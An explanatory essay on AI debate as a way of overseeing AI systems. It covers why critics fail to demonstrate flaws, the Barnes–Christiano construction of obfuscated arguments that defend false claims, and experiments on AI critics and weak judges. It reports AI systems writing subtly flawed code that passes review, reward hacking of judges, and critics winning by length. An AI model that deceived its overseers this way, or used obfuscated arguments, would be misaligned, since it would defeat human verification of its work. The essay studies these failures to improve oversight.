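# Flaws a critic knows about but cannot demonstrate to a judge

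## What does a critic have to show a judge?

In adversarial checking, someone judging work that is too long, too technical or too well guarded to check alone relies on an opponent who gains by finding fault with it. Courts work this way, with a lawyer on each side. Financial markets do too, since short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) have a reason to look for companies with false accounts. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied this method as a way to supervise AI systems whose output people cannot check unaided.

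The arrangement has three parties. The proponent is the one whose answer, work or accounts are under scrutiny. The critic earns a reward for exposing flaws in them. The judge decides between the two, with limited time, skill and access.

A critic has to demonstrate a flaw to the judge, which means presenting it in a form that the judge can check with the means available. This is often easy, and then the arrangement works very well. But when a critic has good reason to believe that a flaw exists and cannot demonstrate it, that critic looks to the judge much like one who is mistaken or lying.

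### Narrowing the dispute

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI system that has drafted a contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what the client wanted. A second system that looks for flaws only has to find one bad clause, and the client can then read those few lines and see whether they defeat the contract's purpose.

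This saves work because one serious flaw is enough to reject the contract, while approving it requires every page to be sound. Whether finding a flaw is easier than confirming that there are none will vary by field. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on oversight, treats the claim that it is easier as a hypothesis that may hold in many domains.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned the asymmetry into a training method. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems learn by playing repeatedly against copies of themselves. The whole proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can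 settle whether the claim holds in a given setting.

A debate can narrow a dispute to something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one AI system, the coder, writes a large pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a program) and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is correct. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), saying that the library does not behave as the coder claims. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented.

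Here the human judge looks up the version number. The judge can award the round without understanding how the rest of the pull request works.

A judge can learn about the whole change from one narrow check because both sides chose what to argue about. An author with a better defence would have used it, and a reviewer with a more damaging objection would have raised that one. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the merit of an opening move depends on every game that could follow from it, yet a single game between two strong players is decent evidence about the move. The strength of this evidence depends on the players' skill. If the proponent is much stronger than the critic, it may get away with lies that the critic cannot refute, so the proposal pits two roughly equal sides against each other.

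The critic also has to commit to where the flaw is. In another of their examples, the two sides dispute a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The critic claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the *first* mistake. Claiming it is the first stops the critic from retreating to an earlier lemma whenever an objection fails. The two sides then narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check by its logical form, even if some of its terms are unfamiliar.

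The 2018 paper reports one small experiment, in which the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were picked at random. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake any. The judge could directly see everything the debaters put forward, a generous condition that often doesn't hold in real life.

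### The judge's workload in the best case

A judge can settle a dispute over a large claim by checking a small part of it. Irving and colleagues explain the mechanism with prime numbers, and the version here adds figures to their example. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when the true count is 78,498. So that the judge doesn't have to count them, the proponent must give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is false, and the critic says which. The proponent splits that half in two, the critic picks again, and after about twenty rounds a single number remains. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and otherwise does nothing harder than addition.

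Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, put a ceiling on the judge's effort for any computation that can take the form of a circuit, meaning a network of simple logic steps with two inputs each. The proponent writes down the result of all *s* steps. The critic either accepts the record or names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the critic's pointer, goes to that step, and reads three more things: the result that the proponent claims for it and its two inputs. If each query reveals one bit, naming one step among *s* takes log₂(*s*) bits, and so

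queries needed ≤ log₂(*s*) + 3.

For a computation of a million steps, log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9, so the pointer needs 20 bits, for a total of 23 queries. A judge working alone might have to go through all million steps. Doubling the computation to two million steps adds one query.

If every step followed correctly from its inputs, the final result would be correct, so when the result is false there is at least one bad step for the critic to name. A critic who bluffs by pointing to a sound step loses, because the judge checks that step and finds it sound.

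The bound doesn't count the work of the proponent, who must still write out a million results, or of the critic, who must still find the bad one. The proof assumes both debaters are all-powerful, so the critic always finds the wrong step. This assumption is harmless for a million logic steps, since an ordinary laptop can recompute them all. It matters when the computation is too long for anyone to repeat, or when the "steps" are claims about physics or a company's revenue that no machine can evaluate mechanically. If one of a million steps is wrong and it could be any of them, a critic who can examine only 10,000 will find it one time in a hundred. The rest of the time, the critic can't tell the judge which step is wrong, even though the answer would take only twenty bits.

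Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power among their open problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had already raised this concern in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, objecting that the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an exponential number of steps.

### Four ways in which demonstration fails

In the best case, the critic can find the bad step, the judge can access the evidence, the flaw already shows in the record, and the judge can follow the check. If any of these conditions is missing, the critic can be right and still lose.

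**The critic cannot locate the error.** Suppose an inventor shows an investor the plans for a machine that will run forever without fuel. An engineer tells the investor that it cannot work because it would violate the conservation of energy. The plans have several hundred parts, each with its own calculation of forces, and the engineer cannot find the calculation that is wrong. An investor who knew physics could accept the conservation law as a demonstration, but one who does not has to take the law on trust too, and the inventor's calculations look more concrete. In AI debate, researchers call an argument obfuscated when both sides know it is wrong but neither can feasibly find the error.

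**The accused holds the evidence.** A tenant suspects that the landlord has padded the heating bill, but the meter is in a locked cellar and the landlord has the key. The tenant may know exactly what is wrong and which number would prove it, so being cleverer or having more computing power would not help. Irving and colleagues give the extreme case of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if neither side ever reveals the coin. Their protocol lets debaters show the judge small pieces of a large body of material, such as part of a web page, but requires those pieces to be genuine. Bernard Madoff, the American financier whose investment business was exposed as a fraud in 2008, kept his trading records from outsiders who had suspected him for years.

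**The evidence does not exist until something fails.** A roofer tells a homeowner that the sealant another firm used will crack after five winters. In the first summer there is no crack to photograph, so even a court order could not produce the evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an AI system is rewarded when the company deploys its code. The system learns to write code that passes human review and undemanding tests but contains subtle problems that will appear in use. Such flaws differ from ordinary bugs in that the critic cannot trigger them now. A reviewer who can name an input that crashes the program can demonstrate the bug, but if the reviewer can only predict that the design will fail under some future load, the judge has to decide how much weight to give the prediction.

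**The critic's reason is an intuition that the judge cannot follow.** A dealer who has handled thousands of antique chairs looks at one and says that it is a modern copy. Asked why, the dealer can only say that it looks wrong. Nothing about the chair is hidden from the buyer, but the dealer has no argument that a buyer without that experience could check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that an AI system may likewise act on statistical patterns in a vast dataset, or on concepts with no short description in ordinary language, and that most methods of supervision depend on the system explaining itself. Irving and colleagues had a related worry that, although a judge can verify that someone has followed a mechanical procedure correctly without understanding the concepts in it, a lot of human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to formalise.

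A single case can fall into more than one category. A company may keep its ledgers private and also structure its transactions so that an investigator who obtained the ledgers could not follow them. The causes are still worth separating because their remedies differ so much. The engineer needs a better way of searching, or rules that do not demand a location. The tenant needs someone with the power to open the cellar. The roofer needs time, or a test that imitates five winters in a week. The dealer needs the buyer to have some reason to trust an unexplained judgement.

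In all four cases, though, the judge sees an accusation without any evidence it can check. Irving and colleagues offer a partial answer for questions that are too hard to settle, which is to instruct the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They require the justification because debate would be useless if a debater could plead ignorance on any question. But this requirement raises the same difficulty, because the judge must also be able to check the claim that a flaw is impossible to find or that a record is out of reach.

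### When the judge could check and does not

Sometimes the critic does everything right and still loses. In the code review, the judge might never look up the version number and instead side with whichever system sounded more confident. Clearer instructions or more careful judges could plausibly reduce this failure of judging, but they would not let the judge see inside the landlord's cellar.

Recent evidence suggests that judges do go wrong in this way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over the culprit in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for instance by adding padding, professional-sounding jargon or fallacies, while keeping the facts of the stories the same. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points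 towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. This probably overstates the effect slightly, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect when tested separately.

AI judges have a version of the same problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge whether a stronger model had solved a coding or logic problem. The judge could see the full problem and proposed answer. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the rate at which judges checked the answer fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken, and judges treated the critic's disagreement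 as testimony to summarise when they could have tested it. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so with only five pairings it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the judges.

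## How can an argument be known to be wrong when nobody can find the error?

Mathematicians can prove that a number is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers, without finding those smaller numbers. By Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2 to the power *p* − 1 by an odd prime *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 must be composite, but the calculation doesn't show that its factors are 7 and 13.

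Anyone can find the factors of 91 by trial and error. RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is the product of two enormous primes that nobody has managed to find, although a computer can show almost instantly, with a more refined test, that the number is composite. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a report from December 2020, use this number to introduce obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest proponent claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself, and supports this with two subclaims (smaller claims that together make up the argument):

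1. It has no such factor below a certain number X.
2. It has no such factor above X.

If both subclaims were true, the false conclusion would follow, so at least one of them is false. The proponent picks X so that, as far as either side can tell, the error is equally likely to be in either subclaim. A critic who could reliably tell which subclaim was false could repeat this on the range it covers, halving the range each time, and find a factor within about 2,000 rounds. So a critic who can't factor the number can't reliably locate the error.

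The proponent can make the same accusation against the critic. The critic's case relies on a proof that the test for composite numbers works, and the proponent can falsely claim that this proof contains an error they can't locate. A judge is unlikely to discover by spot-checking that only the critic is right, because every step of the critic's proof is correct and so are almost all the steps of the proponent's argument.

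Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a debate. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and the critic might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring RSA-2048. The proponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is correct, even though the critic can't find a factor either, since that failure would show very little. Judges could also learn to reject any argument that depends on a notoriously hard computation. The worry is about arguments without such a conspicuous step. In an interview with Filan (2021) on the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that a dishonest debater could get the same effect with a series of confusing claims about physics.

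### What makes an argument obfuscated

Barnes and Christiano describe an argument whose conclusion both sides know is false. It contains a few flawed steps, which are enough to ruin it, but neither side knows where they are. The argument has so many steps that inspecting a few is unlikely to reveal a flaw. The critic's best honest response is that every step has a small chance of being wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* states that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing".

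The judge can't reject all such arguments, because some correct ones look the same. A correct argument can also be long and depend on nearly every step being right, which lets a dishonest critic claim that it contains an error they can't find. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument, a proponent who says that errors are too unlikely to matter, and a critic who disagrees.

An honest proponent wants to reply that if there were an error, the critic would have found it by now. This reply works for the primality proof. In other cases it may be untrue, or the proponent may not know whether it is true. The proponent may also know it is true from long experience of similar problems but, like the antique dealer in the previous section, be unable to convey that experience to the judge.

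A dishonest proponent in AI debate does better with an argument whose error even it can't find. The two sides are usually copies of the same model, so if the proponent knew where the error was, the critic would probably know to look there.

### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic, where "A implies F" (written A ⇒ F) is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false statement F, the proponent picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and A ⇒ F.

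For example, suppose a proponent argues that a certain bridge will hold a 40-tonne lorry, when both sides know from a load test that it will not. The proponent claims that the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰ is even, and that if it is even, the bridge will hold. Exactly one of these claims is false: the first if the digit is odd, the second if it is even. Nobody can compute the digit, so the critic cannot know which claim is false.

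The proponent can then defend each claim by splitting it again. To defend any statement S, it picks a new statement P, again with a 50% chance of being true, and claims both P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S, which together imply S.

- If S is true, both new claims are true, since an implication with a true conclusion cannot fail.
- If S is false and P is true, then P ⇒ S is false and the other claim is true.
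- If S is false and P is false, then P ⇒ S is true, which makes (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S false.

So a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true claim and one false one. Since the proponent starts with one false statement, there is exactly one false claim at the bottom, however many times the two sides repeat the split. After the second round there are four claims at the bottom. Writing B for the statement that the proponent uses to defend A, and C for the one that it uses to defend A ⇒ F, the false claim is as follows:

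| If | then the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A is false and B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A is true and C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Splitting an argument's claims in two ten times gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims at the bottom, which researchers call leaves because the argument branches like a tree. Suppose one leaf is false and the critic doesn't know which. A debate follows a single path down the tree, so the critic has to guess the right branch ten times in a row and reaches the false leaf about 0.1% of the time. A judge who could check leaves at random without repeats would need about 922 checks (0.9 × 1,024) for a 90% chance of finding it.

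Each further round takes the proponent only two more sentences and halves the critic's chance of success.

### Building one in ordinary language

A judge would notice that the digits of π are irrelevant to bridges, so Barnes and Christiano give a method for constructing arguments that sound natural. The proponent looks for a subclaim related to the question that an honest debater might plausibly make. It should be likely to be true if the proponent's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It should also be substantial enough that someone who wrongly assumed it could use it to support the answer. The proponent argues for the subclaim, argues that it leads to the answer, and then repeats the procedure on whatever the critic challenges. Eventually the proponent either reaches a claim that happens to be true or has accumulated so many false assumptions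 that a false conclusion is easy to defend.

The critic may also be unable to find the error in the previous section's dispute over the number of primes below one million, where the proponent's total was two too high. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of work at the AI company OpenAI in the second half of 2019, considers debaters who can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over longer ones. Suppose they can count exactly over blocks of 1,000 numbers, and know the grand total from some other source. If the proponent estimates well, its surplus of two ends up in one or two of the thousand blocks. The critic has to guess which half to challenge at every stage, so it has at most about two chances in a thousand of reaching a block with an error.

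Critics can also lose when they know exactly what to say. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed arguments that stall a debate. In their mathematical model, the judge hears only a fixed number of arguments. The dishonest side can reveal a fact that seems to refute the right answer unless the judge also hears a second fact that cancels it out. The honest side must then use a turn to supply the second fact, or several turns if the explanation is complicated. If each side has ten turns and each misleading fact takes three turns to answer, the honest side can't fully answer four of them, because that would take twelve turns.

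A more patient judge would solve that problem, because the honest side in the model knows all the facts. More patience helps much less against an obfuscated argument, because the critic has nothing decisive to say. Kovařík and Carey do mention an obstacle closer to obfuscation, which their model leaves out. They suggest that a losing debater might deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome more random, as weaker players sometimes do in the board game Go.

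### The physics debates

The evidence that people can construct these arguments comes from the experiments at OpenAI. People who knew a good deal of physics debated questions from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who knew little physics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The questions need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts, and the team chose ones that their debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often could not. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

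Barnes and colleagues had trouble finding good judges. The first were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who tended to rush. But the team reports that the debates didn't work reliably even with very smart and motivated judges who spent around an hour on them. The team later recruited judges through another online service, Positly, and used a screening test to select people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement ensured that the debate questions would be hard for the judges.

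At first the dishonest debaters could get by with simpler tactics. They dodged questions, so the team introduced a format in which the debaters state separate claims, choose one objection to pursue, and let the judge decide the whole debate on the last, narrowest point. Then the dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one of them used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument, and the ice plus the air inside it in another. The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can put questions to an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is now under attack. (Human debaters can't copy themselves, so they approximated this by going back and replaying part of the debate.)

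The next problem, which better rules did not solve, first came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was confident that without friction the water would travel equally far from each, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to claim that the pressure would be higher in one pipe and that its water would therefore go further. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't say why.

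A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing anyway, but Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this. They wanted the judge to settle one small claim, because weighing two large arguments against each other would probably fail in fields the judge didn't understand.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each example is a tree of subquestions, and each subquestion has an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the lower questions are supposed to add up to the dishonest answer above them, but somewhere in the tree they don't, or one of them is plainly worse than the honest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake other than looking at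 every question, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained it.

They then compared the dishonest trees with trees for correct answers, looking for a difference a judge could use. Both kinds of tree were long and depended on many claims being true together. The honest trees already contained about 30 questions with less than half of the argument filled in. The dishonest arguments also did not match the way anyone would actually arrive at the belief, but neither did the honest ones, because honest debaters had to replace their real reasoning, which relied on intuitions and shortcuts, with a longer argument for the judge.

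Even at the bottom of the honest trees, the two sides disagreed very little, and the largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. The logic example has 1,024 leaves and only one flaw, but a judge who misjudges one leaf in a hundred will make about ten mistakes when checking them all.

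This evidence is suggestive, and Barnes and Christiano do not claim more for it. They did not report how often obfuscated arguments beat honest ones. A reader asked in the comments whether they had tested if other experts could find the errors, and the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people shouldn't necessarily consider the matter established. She thought some of the mechanics arguments might look fishy to an experienced person, for example because an argument from energy would normally be simpler, but she said she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

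Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in these experiments, and take this as a sign that debates are likely to drift towards it in some settings. The description seems fair, since the debaters ran into the problem while trying to win. But the conclusion is a prediction about trained AI systems, and a few trees that people built by hand are weak evidence for it. The prediction could be wrong in either direction, because humans may be worse at constructing such arguments than AI systems would be.

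The problem also depends a lot on the task. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who was lying half the time. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. But the stories were only about 28,000 characters long, so a more careful debater could have reread the whole text and found what was missing. The honest debaters in the physics experiments had no text to search, and they were sure of the answer without knowing which of the opponent's claims was false.

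### What debaters with limited computing power can settle

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. Polynomial growth, such as the square of the size, is usually manageable, but exponential growth, such as doubling with every unit of size, usually isn't. For a problem of size 100, the square is 10,000, while doubling 1 a hundred times gives a 31-digit number.

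The original case for debate relied on this theory. A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues showed that with two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers generally believe it is far larger than NP. Cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, a class that includes claims whose proofs are exponentially long.

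These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real AI systems to have. Barnes and Christiano say they had hoped only that a capable model would have compact ways of thinking about a problem that stood in for an enormous explicit argument, and that it could unpack just the parts the judge needed to see. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin–Arthur), which are claims with a proof of manageable length that a judge can check in a reasonable time using random sampling, with a small chance of error.

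Debate stops being reliable when the full written argument is too long for the debaters themselves to check. It can still save the judge a lot of work on shorter arguments, such as the million-step computation in the previous section. So debate may let people verify arguments much too long for them to read, as long as the AI debaters can search the whole argument for errors.

Arguments that can tolerate errors are another exception. Suppose an argument has 1,024 leaves and its conclusion is false only if at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, about 23 random checks would give a 90% chance of finding a false leaf, compared with 922 checks for the argument that a single error can ruin. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could invalidate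 it. They believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

One reason is that experts know more than they can spell out. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it whose every step a layperson could verify. Expert concepts keep the reasoning short, and without them the argument may become so long and unfamiliar that the physicist can no longer spot mistakes in it.

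An AI system could have the same difficulty with a rule of thumb picked up in training. Barnes told Filan that, in theory, the proponent in a debate about such a rule would state how well it performed on each half of the training data, and the critic would challenge whichever figure was wrong. But a model will probably have retained the rule but not the individual examples, so neither side could tell which figure to challenge.

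This limits what a developer can claim about a system it has trained with debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what a developer would have to show to argue that such a system is safe. One requirement is that the debates lead to roughly the same answers as working through the entire argument would. The sketch names obfuscated arguments as the main way this could fail, because a debate might miss an error that the full argument would expose.

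### Two proposed ways out

A critic who can't find the error could start a second debate about whether the proponent's argument is obfuscated. A reader suggested this in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's report, and the reply agreed that it was the natural next step. But the critic's suspicion may come from having solved a lot of physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. The judge can't check that feeling any more easily than the original claim. Other experts' suspicions don't help either, unless one of them can explain to the judge why the argument is suspicious. Kovařík and Carey had made a similar point about debates over whether a debater is arguing fairly, which they thought might sometimes be harder to judge than the original question.

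I think this objection still has some force in fields where the signs of a bad argument are easy to teach, as with RSA-2048.

 The second debate can succeed there because the critic has a reason that the judge can follow.

Another reader proposed that both sides write out their complete arguments before the debate starts, in language the judge can understand. The critic could then search the proponent's text for a contradiction or an unsupported statement and quote it. The reply was that this works, and is close to how one would probably run debates in practice, but that it covers only arguments short enough to write down. In complexity terms, it lets the judge decide only problems in MA.

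In the logic construction, an argument quickly becomes too long to write out as rounds are added. At one second per leaf, a proponent could write out the 1,024 leaves of a ten-round argument in about 17 minutes, but the roughly 1.1 trillion leaves of a forty-round argument would take some 35,000 years. A debate that follows one path through the longer argument needs only forty rounds.

Requiring the full text burdens honest proponents too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that someone making a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Their proposal, prover-estimator debate, keeps the short path but changes what the critic has to show.

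## How well do AI critics get real flaws across to a weaker judge?

Writing a good answer, recognizing a bad one, and saying what is wrong with it are three different abilities. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", a character in the video game Minecraft, but a summary of it puts the king in a medieval kingdom. A model that marks the summary as flawed has detected a problem. If it adds that the setting is a video game, a judge can confirm this from the story's last line.

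### Measuring the gap between detecting and stating

Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models to do all three tasks and compared the abilities on one scale. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question and some rule picks one of them. The better the picked answers, the better the rule. With N = 2, they measured:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer, with no selection.
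- **Discrimination:** the quality of the answer picked by the model's own estimate of how likely each one is to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** the quality of the answer picked by comparing critiques. The model criticises both answers, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

The gap between detecting flaws and stating them is the discrimination score minus the critique score. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it writes two answers to each question, both are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The choice between answers matters only when exactly one is right. If choosing by the model's flaw estimates gives the right answer in 90% of those pairs, the discrimination score is 36 + 43.2 = 79.2%. If choosing by its critiques gives the right answer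 in 70% of them, the critique score is 36 + 33.6 = 69.6%, and the gap is 9.6 percentage points.

On summaries of stories and articles, Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap that stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. They concluded that even large models may know of problems they do not put into words. The gap was also positive on a logic task in which the model had to satisfy a list of conditions at once and a critique had to name one that failed.

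On six-digit addition and multiple-choice questions about a text, critiques picked better answers than the model's own flaw estimates did. One likely reason is that the model had to criticise every answer, even a perfect one, and a program with access to the correct answers then discarded the invalid critiques. If the model gave a digit only a small chance of being wrong, it could name that digit and the program would check it, but nothing checked its flaw estimates. On the reading questions, correcting a wrong answer was also easier than telling whether an answer was wrong.

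A positive gap can also be misleading. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise who wrote a summary from its style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be poor. The model would then often be right that a summary was flawed without having noticed any flaw it could state.

When the models did state flaws, they helped people find them. In another experiment, some workers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and others looked for problems. Workers who saw eight AI critiques, which they could check against the original text, found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those working alone. These were 2022 models trained to imitate human examples, so the results are weak evidence about the size of the gap today.

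### Training a critic to convince

A more recent experiment compares detecting a flaw with convincing a judge of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on another model's solutions to competition-style maths problems, using the true answers to set its rewards. In one version, the critic was rewarded for classifying each solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when a weaker AI judge reached the right verdict after reading what it wrote, and it improved only slowly.

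This suggests that the critic could often tell which solutions were wrong before it could get the judge to agree. But the two rewards are not directly comparable, so the experiment does not measure the size of the gap. Kenton and colleagues do not identify the cause, but suggest that the judge may have been too erratic to learn from or too hard to persuade.

The rules also made the critic's job harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. So even after the critic demonstrated a bad step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. This differs from the contract example in the first section, where a single bad clause was enough to settle the question.

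In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both proponent and critic before a smaller, fixed judge. They wanted to know whether a critic would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes to earn rewards for wrong answers. Without a critic, the proponent's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. With one, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%.

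To get this result, the researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, because a critic without a limit learned to win by writing at length. They acknowledge that the limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

### When the judge makes use of the critic

Elasky and colleagues' tests on code and logic, described in the first section, suggest that a critic's ability to detect flaws is not enough for debate to help. The models that solved 60–74% of problems could correctly classify 76–91% of proposed solutions. This gap between classifying and solving appeared in all five pairings of models, including the two in which debate did not help. Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic classified solutions better than the judge could after seeing only the answer.

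In a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added maths problems and reported that debate beats one-sided advice only when the judge is above a "capabilities threshold". In one-sided advice, the proponent defends its answer and nobody replies. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge handles right answers and how well it handles wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be 60.8% accurate but score only 0.378. In each pair, the first model debates and the second judges. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training.

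| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | One-sided advice | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
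| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate. A reader objected that macro-F1 might overstate debate's benefit, because judges who hear only one side tend to approve too much. In reply, they recalculated the results as balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The five gains remained, ranging from 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points.

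But one-sided advice is a weak baseline on the maths problems, where it made every judge worse than seeing the answer alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 after seeing the answer alone, so for that judge the critic only undid the harm caused by the proponent's advocacy. Debate clearly beat seeing the answer alone in four of the eight pairings.

The threshold is also hard to identify. On code, the three judges could solve 65%, 59% and 52% of the problems themselves, and only the strongest benefited from debate. But Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, and it scored 14 points higher with debate than with one-sided advice. So the threshold, if there is one, is in the ability to check an objection, which can be much easier than solving the problem. When the weaker judges did check the critic's argument, they made elementary arithmetic mistakes.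 In a sample of its correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 82% of cases after one-sided advice but only 31% after a debate.

Even the stronger judges may have trusted the critic more than they checked its claims. On the Qwen3.5-122B pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are also hard for judges. But Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic, which leads to more correct verdicts without the critic having demonstrated anything.

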